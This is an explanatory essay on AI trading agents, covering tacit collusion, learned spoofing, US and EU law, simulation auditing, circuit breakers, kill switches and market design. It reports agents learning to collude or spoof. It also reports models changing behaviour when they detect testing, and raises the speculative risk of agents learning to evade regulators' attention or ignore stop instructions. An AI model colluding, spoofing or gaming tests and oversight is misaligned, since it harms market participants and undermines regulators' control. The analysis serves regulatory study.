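Two Q-learning programs can end up earning cartel profits without any agreement between the programs or their owners. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the law tolerates it because people find it hard to sustain, an assumption that may not hold for AI agents.

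The Nasdaq dealers who avoided odd eighths show how much a collusion case can depend on evidence of communication. When the US Justice Department sued 24 dealer firms in 1996, its evidence included recorded phone calls of traders pressing rivals to keep to the quoting convention. Learning programs would leave no such recordings. An American court might also refuse to apply antitrust law, since the Supreme Court held in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) that securities regulation takes precedence where the two clearly conflict.

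Europe has much the same gap. EU competition law covers agreements and "concerted practices", and courts have generally looked for some contact between the firms. The Market Abuse Regulation does not help much. An informed trader who holds back sends no false signal, because nobody has to trade on everything they know. A dealer who quotes a wide spread sends none either, because it is willing to trade at those prices. But the bubble-making agents of Dou, Goldstein and Ji push the price past the asset's true value, and a European regulator could call that an artificial price.

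### An agent that learns to spoof

American and European law differ most over an agent that learns to spoof, as the one in David Byrd's experiment did. American prosecutors would have to show that somebody intended to cancel the orders. At Michael Coscia's trial, the programmer who had written his software testified about what Coscia had asked for. A firm that only told its agent to maximize profit would have given no such instruction. The CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, stated in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing.

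The firm's legal position weakens once its staff notice the pattern. If they leave the agent running, prosecutors can argue that they now intend the cancellations, or are at least reckless under the broader rules. A firm might therefore prefer not to examine its agents' trading closely, unless it has a separate duty to monitor them.

Courts have hardly begun to decide whose state of mind counts when a program trades. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 contract dispute, a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program. It was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing in the same situation. The court's test makes less sense for an agent that developed its strategy after the programmer had finished.

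In Europe, Article 12 could apply from the first misleading order, and it expressly mentions orders that algorithms place and cancel. Regulators would still have to show that the signal was false. Cancellations alone don't prove this, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders. If a market maker posts buy orders for 3,000 shares and withdraws them after bad news, the order book looks the same as it would if a spoofer had done so, even though the market maker was willing to buy.

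Álvaro Cartea and his co-authors define spoofing as manipulative orders that the market maker would prefer not to trade. An auditor could check for that preference in a Q-learning program, without having to establish anyone's intent, by comparing the program's profit estimates after an order has traded and after it has not. The program is posting decoys if it keeps posting orders with higher profit estimates when they fail to trade.

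### Two firms with one vendor's model

If two firms separately license the same model and both get the same recommendation to sell, they have not agreed on anything. In 2025 a federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The position is different if the vendor passes information between its clients. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 because its software used landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors. A trading vendor that used one client's unfilled orders to advise another would face a similar risk. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* notes that a recent California law also protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

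European courts can infer from a firm's silence that it took part in collusion. In the *Eturas* case (2016), a shared booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. A vendor's announcement that its new model "avoids destructive competition" could put trading firms in the same position.

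Manipulation law fits correlated selling poorly, because firms that really want to sell send no false signal. If the shared model spoofs, however, each European firm is responsible for its own orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, states in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the trading rules when it uses a vendor's algorithm. In the United States, prosecutors pursuing the vendor would need to show what it knew. Prosecutors charged the programmer whose company had written Navinder Sarao's software, but dropped the case in 2019 after the jury could not agree.

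### Would liability for effects work?

Goldstein argues that regulators who wait for evidence of communication or intent will miss collusion between machines. He thinks the case for a new approach is even stronger for manipulation, because manipulation threatens the market's stability as well as its competitiveness. He doesn't propose a specific rule.

The main objection is that a rule against parallel behavior would punish ordinary trading. Market makers all widen their spreads before important news, and investors all sell when a company reports a loss. People may lawfully watch their rivals and respond, so banning machines from doing the same would hold them to a stricter standard. The position paper argues that the law tolerated tacit collusion only because it was rare or impossible to prove, not because it was harmless.

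That reply justifies looking for a new rule but does not show how a court would apply one. Suppose a regulator sees two informed traders buy 3 units each and the price rise by $6. The cartel in the worked example of collusion produced this result when the asset was worth $12 more than its starting price. But two competing traders would also have bought 3 units each if the asset had been worth only $9 more. The orders and prices are identical in the two cases, so the regulator has to find out what the traders knew about the asset's value to tell them apart.

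Brunnermeier suggests that the law could reverse the burden of proof and attach liability to outcomes. In the example, the firms would have to produce their forecasts from that day and show that they had valued the asset at $9 above the price. A firm that keeps good records could do this, but it would be harder for a firm whose agent turns market data directly into orders without producing a readable forecast.

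The American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that courts cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react. A remedy is easier to design for software, because a court could order the firm to remove an input or retrain the program. Hiding the last price ended the collusion in Dou and colleagues' quiet market, but it would not correct over-pruning.

Liability based on effects suits spoofing better than tacit collusion, because a regulator can point to a specific misleading order but not to the orders that colluding traders hold back.

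### Duties on the firm that deploys the agent

A regulator who can't prove intent may still be able to show that a firm failed to test or control its program. ESMA's non-binding briefing explains what European regulators should expect. Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA says they should consider retesting after retraining. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This matters for a Q-learning program that updates its table after every trade, since no single update looks important. The simplest solution is to stop the program from learning while it trades and test each new version before release.

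Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA concludes that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. ESMA's briefing followed a review prompted by the 2022 Nordic flash crash, which began with the Citigroup typing error. ESMA expects firms to limit the size of both the whole order and the pieces a program splits it into, and to prevent traders from overriding those limits.

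The rules on algorithmic trading cover any program that sets the price, timing or size of orders, even if a person approves each one. They do not cover a program that only suggests investments, if no algorithm carries out the trades. A language model that gives a thousand traders the same advice could therefore fall outside the rules. AI trading is not currently on the EU AI Act's list of "high-risk" uses, so the act's strictest duties do not apply to it, though the list is reviewed every year.

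American regulators have mostly relied on existing duties. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send. The SEC used it against Knight Capital in 2013 without having to show that anyone intended the faulty orders. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that their existing obligations apply when they use AI.

No publicly known enforcement case involves a trading program that learned by itself to collude or manipulate markets. In 2024 the SEC did fine two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000, but for exaggerating their use of AI.

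Regulators could also require a person to approve an agent's largest trades. Brunnermeier warns that people who have to approve too many trades start approving them automatically, and that a person who cannot understand the agent's reasons approves blindly. Either way, the firm has someone to hold responsible but no more control over the agent than before.

### Certification and auditing in simulation

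*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* goes further and proposes requiring firms to certify reasoning agents before letting them make market decisions. A firm would have to show that its agent does not undermine competition in situations like those the agent will face. The paper builds on work by the economist Joseph Harrington, who distinguished between inspecting an algorithm's workings and testing its behavior. It concludes that only testing is left, because the agents' written reasoning did not reveal collusion.

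The paper argues that regulators should presume these agents will collude. Its own experiments support this only in part, since GPT-5.4 priced competitively when told to avoid collusion. The paper also argues that collusion should be easier in real markets than in simulations, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand. This may be true of shops, but exchanges add noise, which disrupted price-trigger strategies in the trading experiments.

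An auditor could test trading agents for punishment with Tran and Yu's method, by forcing one agent to trade more aggressively in a copy of the simulated market and comparing the copy with the original. The auditor should try deviations of different sizes, because Dou and colleagues' programs ignored the smallest disturbance, and should search for the most profitable one. The results could be read as follows:

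| Profit of the agent that deviates | Rival's reaction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls by more than it rose | Trades aggressively for a while | Punishment that sustains collusion |
| Rises, then falls by less | Reacts weakly or briefly | Punishment too weak to deter cheating |
| Rises, with no later loss | None | A shared error, such as over-pruning |
| Falls at once | Little or none | Competition |

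In the worked example, a cartel member gains $2.25 by buying 4.5 units instead of 3. If both agents then buy 4 units for two rounds, that member loses $4. If the agents had been competing from the start, buying 4.5 units instead of 4 would have immediately cut its profit from $16 to $15.75.

The result of a collusion test depends on which agents the auditor puts together. Two copies of one firm's agent may collude in the test but not with competitors' agents, as happened with pricing programs from separate training runs. Testing an agent alone against recorded prices cannot reveal collusion, because nothing in the recording reacts to the agent. The best test would combine the agents that compete in a market. Firms will not show each other their programs, so a regulator would probably have to run the test.

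An agent may also behave differently during a test. This is unlikely with Q-learning programs, which take only a few numbers as input, but it is a risk with language models. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some advanced models changed their behavior when they detected signs of testing or monitoring. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke this, so the experiments do not show how often it happens in normal use.

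Brunnermeier uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for the wider problem that AI agents can anticipate how people will respond, while people cannot reliably anticipate the agents. He warns that an agent could learn which transactions attract a regulator's attention and which tests are predictable. He presents this as a speculative worst case. It does not describe the Q-learning traders, which have no model of regulators or even of their rivals. Unpredictable tests would still be a sensible precaution against more capable agents.

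His comparison with aspirin helps show what a certificate could be worth. Doctors used aspirin safely for about 70 years before anyone explained how it worked, because its effects were stable and a drug does not adapt to the people studying it. By the same reasoning, behavioral tests can give useful assurance about an agent that stays the same afterward, but much less about one that keeps learning.

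### What American regulators can see

Regulators cannot audit every agent, so they need trading records to decide which ones to examine. For American shares and listed options, the main record is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks orders from placement to trade or cancellation. It is the only source that gives regulators order-level data across venues, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC proposed the CAT less than three weeks after the 2010 flash crash, but the exchanges did not complete it until July 2024.

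The CAT is well suited to finding spoofing. An investigator can see whether an account repeatedly posts large buy orders on one exchange, sells on another and then cancels the buy orders. Tacit collusion is much harder to find, because the database records the orders traders placed but not what they knew or which orders they held back.

The database has been shrinking to save money. Its planners expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it received 154 trillion in 2024. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times the SEC's original estimate, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. According to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026), changes the SEC approved in March reduce how much data the system must retain. That could hamper research on learning agents, whose patterns of behavior may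 appear only over long periods.

The SEC has also allowed the exchanges to remove customers' names and addresses to protect privacy. Investigators must therefore find out who was trading from other sources, such as an older system in which brokers answer requests for data. SIFMA (2026), an association of brokers and banks, wants to replace that system with a secure central one for identifying the accounts behind suspicious trades. Either way, investigators need an extra step to identify the traders, which makes it harder to search for accounts with a common owner.

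The CAT's future is unsettled. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its funding arrangement, but Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court put its ruling on hold so the SEC could do an economic analysis. In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on whether it needed the database at all, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to keep the database, take direct control of it and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same information. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* had reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

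### Europe, and the gaps between markets

In Europe, investment firms must report their trades to regulators by the end of the next working day, including trades in many derivatives. Each report carries a code for the person or algorithm behind the decision. These reports leave out orders that never trade. Trading venues keep the order records and hand them over on request, so a regulator looking for spoofing across five venues may need five sets of data. A 2024 amendment to the Market Abuse Regulation requires national regulators to set up a way to exchange order data from venues with significant cross-border trading. Firms and venues must also report suspicious orders without being asked.

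The algorithm codes would be a good starting point for research, but they don't show whether a program learns. If firms had to report that too, regulators could compare programs that learn with those that don't, which Goldstein says researchers cannot do today.

The CAT does not include futures. To reconstruct another crash like that of May 2010, which began in E-mini futures and spread to shares, American regulators would have to combine CAT data with futures records. They would have to do the same to identify a trader who lost money on shares to gain on a futures position, because the loss and the gain would be in different databases.

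Some crypto exchanges record every trade on a public blockchain, but accounts are identified only by strings of characters, and one trader can open hundreds. Other exchanges keep their order books private and may operate from countries with little supervision. Since the end of 2024, the EU has applied rules against crypto manipulation that cover conduct outside the EU if the token trades on a European platform, but a regulator still needs the foreign exchange's records to prove a case.

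The same problem arises for ordinary assets that trade in several countries. Most securities regulators have signed an international agreement to share information for investigations, but they generally have to request it. A regulator who sees only the losing trades in a scheme may mistake them for bad trades and have no reason to request more information.

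## Circuit breakers, kill switches and market design

Investigations begin after the event, and a flash crash can be over before a regulator notices it, so markets also have safeguards that act during trading. Most of them slow a falling price or limit the damage one firm can do, and few have any effect on collusion.

### Market-wide halts

American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The idea dates from the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 20% in a day. Hui Chen, a finance professor, told MIT Sloan that regulators wanted people to be able to pause and gather information instead of trading in a panic. A halt also gives buyers with spare capital time to arrive, which interrupts the loop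 in which selling drives buyers away.

At the start of the pandemic, the 7% rule stopped the market four times in ten days:

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had halted, so the pauses did not end the selling. But no fall reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, though, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it.

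### The rush before a halt

A trading halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a share has fallen from $100 to $95.50, and trading will end for the day if it reaches $93. A fund needs cash today and would lose $5 a share if it couldn't sell. If it sees a 30% chance that the market will close before it can sell, waiting costs it an average of $1.50 a share, so it will accept any price above $94 now instead of waiting for a better one. Its sale pushes the price closer to $93, which gives the next fund more reason to sell quickly.

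The best-known example is China's circuit breaker. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both limits. It did so again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. After the 15-minute pause that morning, the index fell from the first limit to the second in a minute or two. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

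The two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so anyone who had not sold before the pause had good reason to sell as soon as it ended. However, Chinese investors had other reasons to sell, including the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Share prices kept falling for weeks after the rule was removed, so the rule cannot explain the whole decline.

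*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen et al., 2024) models the magnet effect and predicts that volatility rises sharply as the price approaches the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's data support this prediction, but the working group found no clear sign of a rush to trade before the halts in March 2020. The effect probably depends on how close the limits are and how long traders expect to be locked in. Learning agents trained in a simulator with halts could learn to sell just before one. If they all learned to sell at the same point, the prospect of a halt would give them a new reason to sell together.

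### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

Other halts apply to one share at a time. The first American version, introduced after the 2010 flash crash, paused trading in an S&P 500 share if its price moved 10% in five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Circuit Breaker Doesn't Go Far Enough* called it a nice try but outdated. One weakness was that it reacted only after trades had taken place at bad prices.

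Price bands replaced it from 2013. For most large shares, nobody may trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Bands work well against a single oversized order or a typing error because they prevent the order from using up every bid down to a cent.

Trading pauses worked badly on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds, but to do so they need to know what those shares are worth and be able to trade them. Many shares had opened late or paused, so arbitrageurs cut back their trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter,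 while the index was never down much more than 5%.

The bands then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $98 reopens at $80, and each pause resets the band around the latest price. The price can rise to $84 before the next pause, then to $88.20, $92.61 and $97.24. Getting back to $98 takes four pauses, or 20 minutes. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share and how they set the band afterwards.

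Bands also do little against a patient manipulator. A price that rises 4% every five minutes stays inside a band that moves with it, but rises 60% in an hour. Agents that build a bubble in stages, like those of Dou, Goldstein and Ji, might never trigger a pause on the way up. Informed traders who collude by trading less aggressively are even less likely to trigger one, because they move the price less than competing traders would.

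### When only one venue stops

If a halt covers only some of the venues where an asset trades, sellers can go to the others. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, each with buy orders for 1,000 shares at every cent below the current price. Investors selling 10,000 shares would normally split them evenly, pushing the price down by 5 cents. If one exchange halts, all 10,000 go to the other and the price falls by 10 cents. If market makers there also cancel half their orders, because they relied on the halted exchange for prices or hedging, the price falls by 20 cents.

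When the futures exchange paused trading in 2016, sellers of sterling could still sell elsewhere. American market-wide halts avoid much of this problem because they cover every stock exchange, along with futures and options on shares. They cannot stop trading abroad or on crypto exchanges that list tokens tied to American shares.

Currency markets have no common trading halt. In Euromoney's *Tailored approach to circuit breakers ‘hampering demand’ for exchange-based FX trading*, an executive at a trading-technology firm says that each venue and dealer has to create its own circuit breaker, which leads to inconsistencies. An agent that trades on several venues could learn which one halts last and sell there.

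A trading halt doesn't stop the demands for payment that turn a crash into a crisis. A fund that owes margin at noon still owes it if trading stops at 11:50, but it can no longer sell the halted shares to raise the money. It may instead sell other assets in a market that is still open.

### Limits and kill switches inside a firm

Pre-trade limits are checked before an order reaches the market. The firm or its broker limits the size of each order, the total position and the number of orders per second, and its systems automatically reject any order that would exceed a limit. These limits are the best protection against faulty software and typing errors. They work equally well on a learning agent, since nobody has to understand the agent's strategy to cap its position.

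A firm's trading limits fail if the firm sets them too high or lets traders override them. They also apply to only one firm at a time. If 100 agents at different firms may each sell 1,000 shares and all do so at once, every order passes and the market still has to absorb 100,000 shares.

Some limits protect the firm but harm the market. Hall suggested in 2024 that firms test trading programs in simulated markets with several agents and constrain the programs with closely monitored risk and stop-loss limits. A stop-loss limits what one program can lose, but it adds to the selling in a flash crash. A limit that only prevents new purchases is safer for the market, though it leaves the firm with its losing positions.

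A kill switch cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. EU rules require every algorithmic trading firm to have one. It can stop a program that misbehaves within its limits, but only if someone notices and decides to act. At Knight Capital, the staff's attempted repair made the fault worse. A switch that blocked all orders at once would have limited the loss without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

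The switch leaves the firm's existing positions in place. A market maker that has sold options and hedges them with shares is exposed to price moves once its program stops. This makes people reluctant to use the switch, especially when the position is large. If many market makers use their switches at the same time, the order book empties.

A kill switch is harder to design for an agent built on a language model, because the agent may hold accounts with several brokers and start other programs to do part of its work. The switch should cut off the agent's access at the broker or exchange, because the agent can't be relied on to follow an instruction to stop. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* advises pension funds and other asset owners to find out what a manager's agents can do, who watches them and whether the kill switch works.

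### A market-wide switch for faulty AI models

In June 2026, at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal, Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would restrict or halt trading if faulty AI models set off a crash. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reported this as a measure under consideration, but the speech was more tentative, listing the switch among the questions that research on herding could explore. Breeden did not say who would operate it or what would happen to open positions, and she later said that no blueprint exists.

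Each possible operator of a kill switch has a drawback. An exchange can act within milliseconds, but it sees only its own orders. A regulator can order every venue to stop, but it would need live data and someone on duty with the authority to decide within minutes. A company that supplies a model to many firms could cut them all off at once, but it doesn't see the market and would be deciding what happens to its own customers' trades. All three would also need to know which model produced each order, which the algorithm codes in European trade reports don't show.

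It is also hard to tell a faulty model from one that is responding correctly to bad news. If a bank has really failed, agents that sell its shares are working correctly, and switching them off delays the fall in price without preventing it.

The treatment of open positions matters just as much. Stopping the agents completely would leave their owners unable to hedge. Allowing them only to close positions could add to the selling in a crash, because agents that own shares close their positions by selling. A third design would allow limit orders but forbid market orders, so that agents could still buy from traders who want to sell quickly.

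Whether the switch helps depends on what the agents were doing before it stopped them. Suppose investors and agents are selling a total of 10,000 shares into a market with buy orders for 1,000 shares at each cent, so the price is about to fall by 10 cents. The table shows how far the price would fall if someone switched the agents off before these sales went through, removing both the agents' sales and their buy orders.

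| Agents' share of the selling | Agents' share of the buy orders | Price fall without the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.5 cents |
| 60% | 60% | 10 cents |
| 20% | 60% | 20 cents |

The kill switch helps only if the agents account for a larger share of the selling than of the buying. If the faulty agents are the main market makers, shutting them off makes the crash worse. A sensible version would therefore target particular models or types of order, and regulators would have to know before a crisis what role the agents usually play in the market.

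Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. David Byrd's experiment, which penalized a learner for spoofing, shows that changing the reward can work. But a penalty for moving the price could make prices less informative as well as steadier. In the worked example of collusion, competing traders bought 4 units each and a cartel bought 3. If every agent lost $3 of reward for each unit it bought, competing traders would also buy only 3.

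According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said in its November 2026 assessment that safeguards should develop as firms give agents more authority and independence, but it did not choose a particular kill switch.

### The central banks' simulations of herding

The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that it was testing AI risks through scenarios and simulations, focusing on herding. The Bank was responding to the committee's criticism that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

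The main experiment is a joint project of the Bank, the Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents built on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, and the researchers compare them with managers that follow fixed rules to learn how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. An outline of BIS's *Project Logos* adds two aims directly relevant to safeguards: to examine how stress amplifies the agents' behavior and to explore interventions that could change it.

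The project was still under way in late November 2026, and no public results are known. The closest published evidence is the mutual-fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, in which language-model investors avoided needless runs but were hard to predict.

Comparing language models with rule-based managers is a good design choice because funds that follow fixed rules already herd. Without that comparison, a finding that language models herd too would mean little. But portfolio managers decide how to divide their money among assets, not whether to keep quoting from moment to moment as market makers do. The results may therefore be more relevant to selling that builds up over days than to a flash crash. They will also depend on which models the researchers use and how they word the prompts.

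### Batch auctions

Unlike halts and kill switches, which act in emergencies, the rules for matching orders apply all the time. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, then match them at the single price where supply meets demand.

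Batch auctions remove the profit from being slightly faster. Suppose a market maker offers a share at $100.02, and news raises its value to $100.10. In continuous trading, ten fast traders race to buy at the old price while the market maker tries to cancel. If everyone is equally fast, the market maker loses that race ten times out of eleven, at a cost of 8 cents a share. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't, the ten traders have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up to about $100.10.

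Market makers who lose less to races can quote narrower spreads and have less reason to withdraw when prices move quickly. However, a tenth of a second is far too short for people to find out why a price is falling, so these auctions would not stop a crash that lasts several minutes. An auction of a few minutes can, because it gives buyers time and still produces a price, and many European exchanges switch a share to one after a sharp move. Liquidity in smaller companies improved after Taiwan's exchange gave up batches of several seconds, which is a reason not to use long intervals all day.

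Batch auctions would not prevent collusion, and longer ones might make it easier. Dou and colleagues' programs learned to collude in Kyle's model, which is a kind of batch auction because the market maker combines all the orders in a period and sets one price.

Batching also makes prices more informative about rivals. If a batch combines 100 moments of trading, and a rival buys too much at each one, its total excess is 100 times as large as in a single moment. The noise traders' orders partly cancel, so their typical total is only ten times as large. Cheating is therefore ten times larger relative to the noise, which makes it easier for colluders using a price-trigger strategy to detect. But they have to wait until the next auction to punish it.

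Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved a related result in 2007. In their model, two firms that see only a noisy market price cannot sustain collusion if they can change their output very often, because the price over each short interval reveals too little about a rival's behavior. The firms sell products and reason perfectly, so the result does not carry over directly to learning traders. It still suggests keeping the intervals short and testing learning agents at different interval lengths before choosing one.

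### Speed bumps and tick sizes

A speed bump delays orders by a fixed or random amount. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which gives it time to update certain resting orders before faster traders can exploit an old price. A delay this short has no useful effect in a crash, because the feedback loop takes minutes.

Some speed bumps delay only orders that trade immediately, so market makers can cancel their quotes when a large order approaches. This makes those quotes less reliable than they appear. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced this kind of speed bump in 2015. Haoming Chen and co-authors found that market makers on Alpha benefited, but trading conditions across Canadian venues as a whole got worse.

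A one-sided delay could also weaken competition. In Colliard and colleagues' market, a dealer who slightly undercut its rival could almost double its profit. If the delay lets the rival match the lower price before the customer's order arrives, the two split the sale and the undercutter gains nothing. The usual rule that the earlier order trades first would restore part of the reward for undercutting, so an exchange that adopts the delay should keep that rule.

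Tick size matters mainly on ordinary days, because in a crash the spread is many ticks wide. A smaller tick can limit overcharging by AI dealers that learn from experience, provided they get enough practice with the new prices. Hiding part of the order book, a defense against spoofing, would also make it harder for colluding dealers to detect undercutting.

### Requiring different models

Regulators could also reduce correlated trading by limiting how much of a market depends on one model, for example by capping the share of market making that runs on it. In the earlier example, 100 traders with a correlation of 0.5 typically placed a total order of 71,000 shares. If they were instead split evenly among five models, and traders on different models placed unrelated orders, the typical total would fall to about 32,000.

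A rule requiring trading firms to use different AI models would lose much of its benefit if the models learned from the same data or the firms shared the same risk limits. The rule would therefore have to cover training data and risk limits, and regulators would have to measure how similarly the agents trade under stress instead of counting model suppliers. The rule would also force some firms to use a model they consider worse.

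Unlike halts and kill switches, diversity may also hinder collusion, as separate training did among the product-pricing programs. It would probably not remove over-pruning, because firms would have to change how their programs learn to do that.
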